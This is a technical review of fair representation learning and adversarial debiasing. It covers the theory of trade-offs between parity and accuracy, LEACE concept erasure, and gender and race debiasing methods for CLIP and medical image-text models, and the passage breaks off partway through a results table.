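*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes LAFTR as producing a representation without information about the attribute, "so the prediction based on it will be fair". That holds for demographic parity but not for other meanings of "fair". Model A's yes-or-no output, treated as a single-number representation, contains no information about gender. Yet model A was right about 90% of the men and only 70% of the women, and it fails equalized odds.

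A perfect adversary guarantees neither equal accuracy nor equalized odds. It doesn't guarantee good results for anyone either, since it would also pass an embedding that is the same for everybody.

### What parity costs when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

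Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are qualified for a job. Any classifier that accepts the same share r of each group must misclassify at least |0.6 − r| of the first and |0.3 − r| of the second. These two bounds sum to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

The choice of r determines which group the errors fall in. If r is 60%, the first group can have no errors, but half of those accepted from the second group are unqualified. If r is 30%, the second group can have no errors, but half of the qualified people in the first group are rejected. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If the first group makes up 90% of the data, setting r to 60% lowers overall accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

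If removal is only partial, the bound falls to the base-rate difference minus the remaining parity gap. In this example, a 12-point gap lowers the minimum from 0.3 to 0.18. A perfect classifier has a 30-point parity gap, which makes the minimum zero.

Zhao and Gordon trained an adversary on the census data used in earlier studies, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. The weight in the table is λ, the multiplier on the adversary's loss in the training objective.

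| Weight | Parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap with only a small increase in error. Raising the weight to 50 barely narrowed the gap further and added far more errors. The error sums are well above the theoretical minimum, which at a weight of 5 is 0.197 − 0.032 = 0.165, so most of the error came from the difficulty of predicting income rather than from the trade-off.

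The accuracy gap barely changed. Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing, but it rose again at the highest weight. The model came close to parity by getting worse for both groups. Between no adversary and a weight of 50, the error rate rose from about 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women (calculated from the totals).

Another of their theorems shows when equal accuracy would follow. It limits the accuracy gap to the sum of three quantities:

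- how far apart the groups' representations are
- the errors that even the best rule for each group would make
- how often the best rule for one group disagrees with the best rule for the other

A perfect adversary reduces only the first term to zero. When base rates differ, the other two terms add up to at least that difference. With base rates of 60% and 30%, for example, the theorem's upper bound on the accuracy gap is at least 30 points.

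### Why overall and within-label removal conflict

A model can be trained for both criteria by using two adversaries, one that receives only the embedding and one that also receives the true label. With a binary label, however, both adversaries can fail completely only if the embedding is useless for the task or the label is unrelated to the attribute.

Let y = 1 for doctors and 0 for others, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of men and women who are doctors. Take any yes-or-no rule g on the embedding. Let t be the share of doctors who get a yes and f the share of non-doctors who do. If the embedding is independent of gender within each label, t and f are the same for women and men, so

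$$P(g=1\mid a)=\pi_a t+(1-\pi_a)f=f+\pi_a(t-f)$$

Subtracting women's rate from men's gives a parity gap of

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(t-f)$$

If the embedding is also independent of gender overall, this gap is zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, t must equal f, so g outputs yes equally often for doctors and non-doctors. This holds for every rule g, so the embedding carries no information about who is a doctor.

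Model B fits the formula. It labelled 80% of doctors and 20% of non-doctors as doctors, among both men and women. Those rates differ by 0.6, and the share of doctors differs by 0.2 (60% of men and 40% of women), so the gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To close that gap and keep equalized odds, the model would have to lose its ability to tell doctors from non-doctors. The proof needs a binary label, because with three or more values the differences can cancel out.

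If label and attribute are unrelated, both kinds of removal are possible together. Independence within each label then implies overall independence, because π₁ equals π₀ and the formula gives every rule a parity gap of zero. The converse is false. Suppose half of each gender are doctors and the embedding is a single bit, equal to 1 for female doctors and male non-doctors. The bit reveals nothing about gender until it is combined with the label, and then it reveals gender exactly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give this example in abstract form in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They also prove the conflict, which they note was already known in research on fair classification. Their new contributions are a linear version and measurements of the losses it causes.

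### The linear version

He and colleagues study LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It has no adversary and no training loop. It applies one fixed formula to existing embeddings:

$$r(z)=z-W^{+}PW(z-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average embedding. The matrix W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from each embedding gives both groups the same average. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

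Belrose and colleagues proved that if the groups have equal averages, and only then, no linear model can predict the attribute better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss. They also call the result "statistical parity", but they mean equal average linear scores, which is a weaker condition than equal decision rates. If the women's scores are −1 and 1 and the men's are −3, 1, 1 and 1, both average zero, but a cut-off at zero accepts 50% of the women and 75% of the men. So LEACE doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a perfect adversary would.

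The conflict reappears in terms of averages. Let q be the share of people with a positive label, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of men among those with and without it, and m₁ and m₀ the average embeddings for the two labels. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between embedding and gender within each label. The overall covariance is then

$$\text{Cov}(z,a)=(1-q)c_0+qc_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

LEACE makes the left side zero. If label and gender are associated, and the average embedding still differs between labels, the last term is not zero. At least one within-label covariance must then be non-zero to cancel it, and a linear attacker who knows the label can use that covariance to help predict gender.

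The same cancellation also makes the model worse at its task. Suppose a score averages 1 for doctors and 0 for others in both groups, and 60% of men and 40% of women are doctors. The score then averages 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, and equalising the two means lowering men's scores by 0.2 relative to women's. This leaves male doctors only 0.8 above female non-doctors, while female doctors are 1.2 above male non-doctors. If the shares of men and women who are doctors differed by 0.77 instead, the distance of 0.8 would shrink to 0.23. In that case, if the scores follow bell curves and originally ranked the male doctor above the female non-doctor in 90% of pairs, they would now do so in about 62%.

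### What He and colleagues measured

He and colleagues found a difference of 0.77 in their medical data, 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. A chest tube is a privacy concern rather than a demographic trait, but the same mathematics applies.

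They also tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, most of which were weakly associated. The CelebA embeddings came from four vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), and the X-ray embeddings came from three. They used images of three separate groups of people to fit the eraser, train the attackers and run the evaluation.

The results below are for RAD-DINO, the main X-ray encoder. Each is an AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5.

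| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Predicting the tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| The same, better of linear and neural attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Predicting the tube among all images, better attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

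LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from comparing images with a tube to images without one, as the theory predicts. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could still predict the tube from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.771. A common privacy check would have missed this because the attack reached 0.804 on all images, while the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, so the embeddings seem to reveal nothing extra.

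On CelebA, the better attacker still reached 0.860–0.900 within labels after LEACE, which left at least 91.5% of the original leakage for every encoder. Most of this leakage is non-linear information, which LEACE was not designed to remove, so it isn't evidence of the conflict. The linear attacker is the fairer test, and with CLIP embeddings it reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

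The cleanest evidence comes from a follow-up analysis that fitted LEACE on the same X-ray embeddings it was meant to protect, which rules out sampling error in its guarantee. A linear attacker given the diagnosis still had small but real success, reaching 0.564 among images without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it.

Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE, removes the difference between the attribute groups' averages within each task label but keeps the part of the association that the label accounts for. Fitting it requires both attribute and task labels, but afterwards one formula applies to every embedding. On the X-rays, it reduced the linear classifier's loss by 76%, to 0.042, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. In the follow-up analysis, it lowered the linear attacker's scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

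The method's benefit depends on a strong association between the two attributes. It eliminated about two thirds of the loss from cross-group comparisons in the most strongly associated third of the CelebA pairs, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the least associated third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the statistical test fixed in advance. The medical evidence comes from a single pair of attributes, with only 34 images per test fold showing a tube but no pneumothorax.

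### What carries over to an adversary

He and colleagues did not test adversarial training, but their proof for full independence still applies because it makes no assumption about how the independence came about. If an adversary that sees only the embedding fails completely, the embedding must either be useless or reveal the attribute among people with the same label. The warning about population-wide checks applies for the same reason.

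A perfect adversary would cause far larger performance losses than those measured. After LEACE, a neural network could still detect pneumothorax almost as well as before by using non-linear information. A perfect adversary would remove that information too. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, any classifier's error rates on X-rays with and without a tube would then add up to at least 0.77. Real adversaries are imperfect, so they should reduce performance less but also protect less against bias.

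### Conditional adversaries and partial removal

Supporters of adversarial debiasing can reply that it need not achieve both kinds of removal, or either one completely. Training against an adversary that receives the true label avoids the conflict because it targets only independence within each label, which a perfect classifier satisfies. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* uses this approach and argues that equal error rates, unlike demographic parity, remain compatible with perfect prediction when base rates differ.

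Satisfying equalized odds can mean giving up demographic parity. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a dataset are doctors, a perfect doctor search would return those shares, and anyone could use its results to guess gender with 60% balanced accuracy. The same tradeoff appears in training. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports that LAFTR, when trained for demographic parity, had a parity gap of 2.9 points, while its gaps in false positive and false negative rates added up to 24.4 points. When trained for equalized odds, it had a parity gap of 12.5 points and error-rate gaps that added up to 7.4 points.

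Partial removal, which allows some parity gap instead of requiring zero, is reasonable when the association is weak but works poorly when it is strong. Suppose a developer wants equalized odds and accepts a parity gap of up to 12 points. By the formula (π₁ − π₀)(t − f), the hospital search can then have a true positive rate 60 points above its false positive rate, as model B does. For the X-rays, where the base rates differ by 0.77, the same 12 points allow a margin of less than 16 points. Such a detector might catch 58% of collapsed lungs while flagging 42% of healthy ones, which makes it nearly worthless.

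A conditional adversary also protects only the task whose labels it was trained with. This is a serious limitation for CLIP, because its users write their own descriptions. Removing gender altogether from CLIP's image embeddings would apply to every description, including those that depend on gender. For "a photo of a woman", the base rates are 100% for women and 0% for men, so the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

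## How is the method applied to CLIP and similar models?

Few groups can afford to train a model like CLIP from scratch, and outsiders have no access to its training data. Adversarial debiasing of vision-language models therefore starts from a pretrained model and adjusts a small part of it. The developer has to choose what input the adversary receives and which part of the model to train against it.

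An adversary that receives the image embedding affects every query, including those that should depend on gender. If the adversary receives similarity scores instead, the developer can apply it only to queries that should be neutral, because each score belongs to one query. However, the guarantee is narrower, since even a perfect adversary on ten scores would guarantee nothing about an eleventh query.

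An adversary is hard to train on text embeddings because, unlike a photograph of a person, a query such as "a photo of a smart person" describes nobody in particular and so has no gender label to predict. Methods that correct text embeddings therefore need another training signal.

Training can change a few extra inputs to the text encoder, a layer added after an encoder, or the encoders' own weights. Letting training change more could in principle remove more gender information, but it can also destroy more of CLIP's other abilities.

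### Two tokens and ten trait words

Berg and colleagues gave the adversary CLIP's similarity scores and changed only the text input. A text encoder breaks a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers before processing them. A learnable token is a list of numbers that is set by training and doesn't represent a word. Berg and colleagues put two of these tokens in front of every query and left the rest of CLIP frozen, so training adjusts at most a few thousand numbers in a model with more than 100 million.

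The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of FairFace photographs with gender labels, and ten queries of the form "A photo of a … person". The trait words are good, evil, smart, dumb, attractive, unattractive, lawful, criminal, friendly and unfriendly.
2. Run the photographs through the frozen image encoder. Run the queries, with the two learnable tokens in front, through the frozen text encoder.
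3. Compute the ten similarity scores of each photograph.
4. Let the adversary predict gender from those ten numbers. It is a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.
5. Update the adversary for ten batches so that it predicts better, then the tokens for ten batches so that it predicts worse, and repeat.

The adversary trains alone for the first two passes through the data, so it is already competent when the tokens begin training. A full run took about three hours on one GPU.

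The tokens can move a query's embedding but not a photograph's. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the first records gender. A man's photograph is at (0.28, 0.96), a woman's is at (−0.28, 0.96), and the query "a photo of a smart person" is at (0.28, 0.96). The man scores 1.00 and the woman 0.84. If the tokens shift the query to (0, 1), both score 0.96, and the adversary can't predict gender from these scores better than chance. The photographs' embeddings still differ in the first coordinate, so another query could separate them. The real task is harder because the same two tokens have to work for all ten queries.

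A model that gave every photograph the same score would also defeat the adversary. To prevent this, Berg and colleagues add CLIP's contrastive loss, computed on captioned photographs from a collection called Flickr30K. The tokens should minimise

$$L_{\text{tokens}}=w\,L_{\text{con}}-L_{\text{adv}}$$

while the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$, its cross-entropy. The paper prints this loss with a plus sign in front of $L_{\text{adv}}$, although its text says that the tokens maximise the adversary's loss. Minimising the printed version would train the tokens to help the adversary. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, make the same slip when they summarise the method.

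The weight w, which the paper calls λ, multiplies the contrastive loss, not the adversary's loss, so a smaller w gives the adversary's loss more relative weight. Berg and colleagues set w to 0.05, which corresponds to λ = 20 in the objective given earlier.

### What each loss contributes

Berg and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together on CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model. Recall@5 is the percentage of captions for which the right photograph is among the top five results.

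| | MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL | Flickr recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.233 | 0.104 | 85.9 |
| Tokens trained with the adversary alone | 0.073 | 0.021 | 64.2 |
| Tokens trained with the contrastive loss alone | 0.247 | 0.104 | 90.6 |
| Tokens trained with both | 0.113 | 0.036 | 88.5 |

For a single query, the larger gender's share of the top thousand faces would fall from 63% to 54% with the adversary alone and to 56% with the adversary and the contrastive loss together. With the adversary alone, the search misses the right photograph far more often, and adding the contrastive loss restores its accuracy.

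Recall with both losses is higher than in the original model, but this comparison understates the harm debiasing does to performance, because the contrastive loss trained the tokens on Flickr captions and the test photographs come from the same collection. Tokens trained on those captions without an adversary reached a recall of 90.6, about two points more than with one. ImageNet accuracy is a cleaner check, and it fell by about 1%.

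The same caution applies to the comparison with CLIP-clip, an earlier method with no adversary that deletes the embedding coordinates most informative about gender. At a MaxSkew of 0.073, the same as for the adversary alone, CLIP-clip had a recall of 78.5, so the adversary was clearly the worse choice without the contrastive loss. A milder setting of CLIP-clip gave a MaxSkew of 0.122 and a recall of 82.6, compared with 0.113 and 88.5 for the adversarial and contrastive losses together. But CLIP-clip was not trained on Flickr captions, and it too lost only about 1% on ImageNet.

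Much of the loss in recall comes from the added tokens. Adding two untrained tokens to every query lowered recall from 85.9 to 70.1 before any adversary was involved, and a third token lowered it to 64.5. Berg and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they attribute the lost performance to the tokens and not to adversarial learning, because training against the adversary lowered recall by another six points, to 64.2. Still, the contrastive loss is largely repairing damage caused by the choice to debias through added tokens.

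In another experiment, Berg and colleagues let the adversary's gradient change larger parts of CLIP, without the contrastive loss. The alternatives were much worse. CIFAR-100 is a test of object recognition with 100 categories.

| Part trained | MaxSkew@1000 | Flickr recall@5 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 86.1 | 66.5% |
| Two tokens | 0.073 | 64.2 | 54.3% |
| Projection layer | 0.642 | 62.3 | 40.6% |
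| Text encoder | 0.691 | 67.8 | 43.4% |
| "Full" fine-tuning | 0.688 | 18.6 | 6.6% |

Even the last row involves only about a quarter of the model's parameters, mainly the last three layers of each encoder. A score of 0.691 is almost the maximum for two groups, so training meant to remove gender bias had made the top thousand faces nearly all of one gender for practically every query.

Berg and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible cause is the overshoot described earlier, which leaves gender readable with the sign reversed. Another is collapse, in which all photographs get almost the same score. Tiny differences then decide the ranking, and MaxSkew depends only on the ranking. The severe loss of accuracy in the last row suggests collapse, though both could have happened.

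For a master's thesis, *Racial and Intersectional Debiasing of Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Hoepfinger (2023) ran the released model and measured reductions of 51.1% in MaxSkew and 65% in NDKL. These are close to the published reductions of 52% and 65% for the version trained with both losses, so the rerun is better read as a successful replication than as the failure Hoepfinger reports. Hoepfinger compared the results with 69% and 80%, the published reductions for the version trained with the adversary alone. Hoepfinger also retrained the method for race and for combinations of race and gender. Berg and colleagues found that the gains of their gender model shrank on other datasets and attributes.

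### DeAR: subtracting a residual from the image embedding

In *DeAR*, Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) applied the adversary to the image embedding. They assume that an embedding is the sum of a part that carries gender, race and age and a part that doesn't. A single linear layer, added after the frozen image encoder, learns to estimate the first part, which they call the residual. Subtracting this estimate from the embedding should leave the second part. They leave the text encoder unchanged.

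The evidence for a linear layer is weak. It comes from 10,000 pairs of photographs, each pairing a photograph of a woman with one of a man. A linear function was fitted to predict the difference between the text embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man" from the difference between the two image embeddings. The error on new pairs was below one part in a million, but the target was the same for every pair, so a regression with a constant term could fit it perfectly without using the photographs.

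Training has two stages. First, an attribute classifier learns to predict race, gender and age from CLIP's original embeddings. Then the residual layer trains against that classifier, with the loss

$$L=w_r L_{\text{rec}}+w_e L_{\text{conf}}-w_c L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the distance between the new embedding and the original one, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, and $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the highest probability the classifier gives to any group. The last two terms are sums over the three attributes. Seth and colleagues added $L_{\text{conf}}$ because the cross-entropy term alone made the classifier confidently predict the wrong group, which is another case of overshoot. Penalising confidence has the same purpose as Roy and Boddeti's entropy loss.

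DeAR uses an adversarial loss but not adversarial training, because its classifier stays fixed once the residual layer starts to learn. A fixed classifier that relies on one coordinate, like the one in the earlier worked example, no longer detects gender once that coordinate is neutral, even if another coordinate still reveals it. Seth and colleagues argue that the fixed classifier can keep supplying useful gradients as the embeddings change, but this is true only for the features it already uses.

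DeAR was trained on FairFace and evaluated using MaxSkew@1000 for flattering and unflattering captions. For CLIP, gender skew fell from 0.29 to 0.17 on the flattering captions and from 0.36 to 0.14 on the unflattering ones. Race skew fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.55 to 0.40 on the flattering captions and from 0.84 to 0.62 on the unflattering ones.

Seth and colleagues objected to testing only on cropped faces, which contain nothing that could justify or refute a caption, so they built PATA, a set of 4,934 web photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene, each with its own captions. The improvements on PATA were small, with gender MaxSkew@100 falling from 0.13 to 0.10 for flattering captions and from 0.25 to 0.23 for unflattering ones.

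Some racial skews in FLAVA, another vision-language model, rose after debiasing. For flattering captions on FairFace, for example, the skew rose from 0.48 to 0.59. Seth and colleagues attribute such increases to excessive optimisation, which changes the favoured group. In one case, the captions favoured Middle Eastern faces before debiasing and East Asian faces afterwards.

DeAR also lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.8% on ImageNet and from 43.8% to 39.6% on a facial expression test. Using one residual layer for all three attributes lowered accuracy much less than applying three separate layers in sequence, which cut ImageNet accuracy to 44.4%.

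### SANER: neutral captions in place of an adversary

Hirota and colleagues objected that both methods need photographs with attribute labels, which in practice means collections of faces. They also objected that DeAR removes gender from the image embedding even when the query is about gender.

SANER is an alternative that debiases text embeddings without an adversary. For training, it rewrites a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" into a neutral version, "A person is eating salad", and a version for each gender. A small network added after the frozen text encoder is trained to adjust the neutral caption's embedding until it is equally similar to the female and male versions. The loss is the standard deviation of the two similarities, so it is 0.05 when they are 0.80 and 0.70, and zero when they are equal.

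A second loss keeps the embeddings of the original captions close to their initial values, so the network learns to leave the embedding of "a female doctor" mostly unchanged. A contrastive loss with a very small weight keeps captions matched to their images. Because the photographs don't need to be labelled, Hirota and colleagues could train on 170,624 captioned everyday scenes from COCO, a standard dataset.

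They then compared SANER with Berg and colleagues' tokens on CLIP ViT-B/16, using the original adjectives and two new groups of queries. The figures are gender MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace.

| Queries | Original CLIP | Berg and colleagues | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, such as "clever" | 0.229 | 0.123 | 0.089 |
| Occupations, such as "nurse" | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.145 |
| Activities, such as "cooking" | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.077 |

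The tokens nearly halved the skew for adjectives, the kind of word used to train them. They reduced it only a little for occupations and not at all for activities. This is as expected, because the adversary reads ten scores and training does not push the tokens to correct any other query. The comparison comes from a paper on a rival method, but it used the released tokens, and its result for adjectives is close to the published one. DeAR could not be reproduced for the comparison because its paper left out necessary details.

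SANER also reduced skew by race and age. For occupations, race skew fell from 0.574 to 0.457, but age skew fell only from 1.211 to 1.126. ImageNet accuracy was 65.2% with SANER, compared with 65.4% for the original model and 64.1% with the tokens.

CLIP's text encoders are also used to guide image generators, so Hirota and colleagues put their SANER-debiased encoder into Stable Diffusion 2.1 and prompted it for photographs of people in various occupations. The more common gender made up 86% of the images on average with the original encoder and 78% with SANER (calculated from their parity score). When the prompt named a gender, SANER's images always showed it. A method that projects gender out of every text embedding showed the named gender in only 58% of the images for "female" and 79% for "male".

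SANER makes a neutral query equally similar to two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman. But search results depend on the query's similarity to photographs, and a query equally similar to both sentences can still be more similar to photographs of one gender. This is one reason a skew of 0.145 can remain for occupations. Hirota and colleagues suggest debiasing the image encoder as a next step.

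### Why debiasing can break the match between images and texts

CLIP is useful only if it gives high scores to images and texts that belong together. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found that removing bias often damages this alignment, a problem they called over-debiasing. They tested CLIP-clip and Biased-prompts, a method that projects the attribute out of text embeddings. Across four sizes of CLIP and three attributes, these methods reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Neither method uses an adversary, so the study doesn't directly measure the effect of adversarial methods, but its explanation applies to any method that edits only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings.

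The two-coordinate example shows the mechanism. A man's photograph at (0.28, 0.96) and the caption "a photo of a man" at the same point have a score of 1.00. Deleting the gender coordinate from the caption alone, and rescaling it to length one, moves it to (0, 1) and lowers the score to 0.96. The loss is small here, but across thousands of captions that compete for the same photograph it can change which one wins. Deleting the coordinate from both sides restores the score to 1.00. (A woman's photograph would then match the caption equally well, which is the intended effect for neutral queries and a fault for this one.)

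Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli found that bias differs between CLIP's image and text embeddings, so editing both in the same way isn't enough. They used association tests, which measure whether, for example, male terms are closer to science and female terms to the liberal arts. The image embeddings had a statistically significant association between men and careers. In the text embeddings, the significant associations were for race and for gender with science, and the gender-science association had the opposite sign to the one in the image embeddings. CLIP-clip finds the coordinates that reveal gender in image embeddings and deletes the same coordinates from text embeddings, where they may encode something else.

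Their remedy estimates the biased part of each embedding, on both sides, and subtracts it. Two small networks make the estimates while CLIP stays frozen. They train on face photographs with captions built from the labels, such as "This is a photo of a middle-aged white male", using two losses:

- The alignment loss makes the two estimates correspond. It compares the estimated text bias with a large store of recent captions and the estimated image bias with the matching photographs, then penalises any difference between the two patterns of similarity.
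- The counterfactual loss swaps "male" for "female" in a caption at random. It then requires the debiased caption, swapped or not, to match photographs as the original caption did. This removes the effect of the gender word and preserves the rest.

The results for gender on CLIP ViT-B/16, with training on FairFace, were as follows. The last two columns are recall@5 on Flickr.

| | MaxSkew@1000, FairFace | ImageNet accuracy | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
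|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 68.31% | 96.4 | 85.5 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 68.00% | 95.4 | 83.0 |
| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 65.07% | 94.3 | 86.1 |
| Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli | 0.080 | 68.05% | 96.6 | 84.3 |

The paper's method has the lowest skew and nearly the original accuracy. The paper puts its losses in accuracy and recall at less than one point, but the table shows a loss of 1.2 points in image retrieval. *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2025) reports a similar loss on COCO, from 58.3 to 56.8. The older methods did less harm here than the paper's word "drastic" suggests. CLIP-clip lost 0.3 points on ImageNet, and Biased-prompts was better than the original model at image retrieval. CLIP-clip did more damage to the smaller ViT-B/32, whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.6%.

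An ablation tests the explanation more directly. Removing the alignment loss lowered the gender model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.05% to 67.84% and its image-retrieval recall from 84.3 to 83.4. If mismatched bias were the main cause of the damage, both should have fallen further. The alignment loss did help with race, where MaxSkew was 0.528 originally, 0.492 without the loss and 0.353 with it. The evidence therefore supports treating both sides, but it doesn't establish that misalignment accounts for most of the lost accuracy.

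### Debiasing without training

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also edits both image and text embeddings, but uses a formula instead of training. The method embeds sentences such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and takes the direction between them as the gender direction. It then splits every embedding into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. The formula shrinks the first part by an amount that balances removing gender information against changing the embedding, whereas earlier projection methods set that part to zero. For the photograph at (0.28, 0.96), the formula would reduce the gender coordinate to 0.11.

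They compared this with Berg and colleagues' tokens on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. MaxSkew here uses the make-up of each dataset as its target, and the groups on COCO combine gender with skin tone.

| | Flickr30K recall@5 | Flickr30K MaxSkew@1000 | COCO recall@5 | COCO MaxSkew@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 91.0 | 0.203 | 83.8 | 0.134 |
| Berg and colleagues | 87.2 | 0.129 | 77.2 | 0.128 |
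| Lian and colleagues | 90.4 | 0.118 | 81.1 | 0.101 |

In this test the tokens lowered recall by 3.8 points on Flickr and 6.6 on COCO, where they hardly reduced the skew. Berg and colleagues had reported a gain in recall on Flickr, so how well the contrastive loss protects recall seems to depend on the model and the set-up. The formula did better on all four measures and needed no labels, adversary or training run.

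Lian and colleagues also confirmed that correcting both images and texts reduces bias more than correcting either alone. MaxSkew on Flickr30K was 0.134 after correcting only the images, 0.133 after correcting only the texts, and 0.118 after correcting both. Their guarantee limits how much a similarity score can change, but not how many searches return wrong results, and recall on COCO still fell by 2.7 points.

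## Does it make medical image-text models fairer?

A medical scan usually has a right answer, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, whereas a search for "a smart person" has none. Unequal errors therefore matter more in medicine than unequal associations. Glaucoma causes irreversible loss of sight and often has no symptoms, so a patient whose case a model misses may go untreated. *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that people in Black communities are 4.4 times as likely as White people to have undiagnosed and untreated glaucoma. A detector that missed more cases among Black patients would make this disparity worse.

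### Why medicine is a hard case

Many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Yi, Xiong and colleagues note in *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) that cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) is more common in Asian patients than in Black or White patients in CheXpert Plus, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Because of Zhao and Gordon's trade-off, demographic parity forces diagnostic errors when disease rates differ like this. If 30% of one group and 15% of another have a disease, a detector that flags 22.5% of each must miss at least 25% of the cases in the first group and flag at least 8.8% of the healthy people in the second. Equalized odds is therefore the better criterion wherever the diagnoses are reliable.

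A model can also use the difference in rates as a shortcut. If it can detect race from an X-ray, it can raise its estimate of cardiomegaly for Asian patients whatever their hearts look like. Hiding race removes the shortcut, but it may also remove signs of disease that are correlated with race. In *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) say that disease features in medical images are entangled with attributes such as sex and with the type of scanner. They also warn that differences in equipment between hospitals can reduce accuracy and fairness.

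Fairness is hard to measure when groups are small. Luo and colleagues built the main dataset for glaucoma, Harvard-FairVLMed, from 10,000 patients of one Boston eye hospital. Each record pairs an image of the back of the eye with a clinical note. By race, 77% of the patients are White, 15% Black and 8% Asian. Separately, 4% are Hispanic and 1.7% prefer to speak Spanish. The test set has 2,000 patients, so it should contain about 80 Hispanic patients and 34 Spanish speakers. If half of those 34 have glaucoma, one missed case lowers the group's true positive rate by about 6 percentage points.

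The labels can also be unreliable. Software extracted the diagnoses for the original CheXpert X-rays from radiologists' reports. Luo and colleagues argue that the resulting errors can lead to wrong conclusions about fairness. Their own glaucoma labels come from tests of each patient's field of vision.

### AdFair-CLIP: an adversary for chest X-rays

Yi and colleagues trained an adversary alongside a CLIP-style model of chest X-rays and reports. Berg and colleagues had kept CLIP's encoders frozen, but AdFair-CLIP trains both of them. The image encoder turns an X-ray into 2,048 numbers, and the text encoder turns the report into 768. Further layers convert each list into an embedding of 512 numbers for the contrastive loss. The adversary works on the longer lists, joined into one list of 2,816 numbers, and predicts the patient's race or, in a separate model, gender. The encoders minimise

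$$L_{\text{con}}-0.3\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

while the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$, a cross-entropy that gives more weight to patients from groups with few members in the batch.

This adversary doesn't receive the diagnosis as a separate, fixed label, so training against it pushes the model toward demographic parity. Reports often state the diagnosis, but it reaches the adversary only through text features that training can change. If cardiomegaly is more common in one racial group, training therefore pushes the encoders to remove information about cardiomegaly as well as race.

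Yi and colleagues selected 450 test images from CheXpert Plus, 90 for each of five diseases, and balanced them by race and gender. The first test was zero-shot classification. In the few-shot test, they froze the image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output, using 10% of the labelled CheXpert Plus training images. The transfer test was the same, except that the encoder had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital.

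The table shows the equalized-odds gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, in percentage points. FairCLIP, Luo and colleagues' method, has no adversary. The last column shows AdFair-CLIP's percentage improvement over ordinary CLIP, averaged across five fairness measures.

| | Ordinary CLIP | FairCLIP | AdFair-CLIP | Average improvement |
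|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, zero-shot | 15.80 | 8.99 | 6.04 | 54% |
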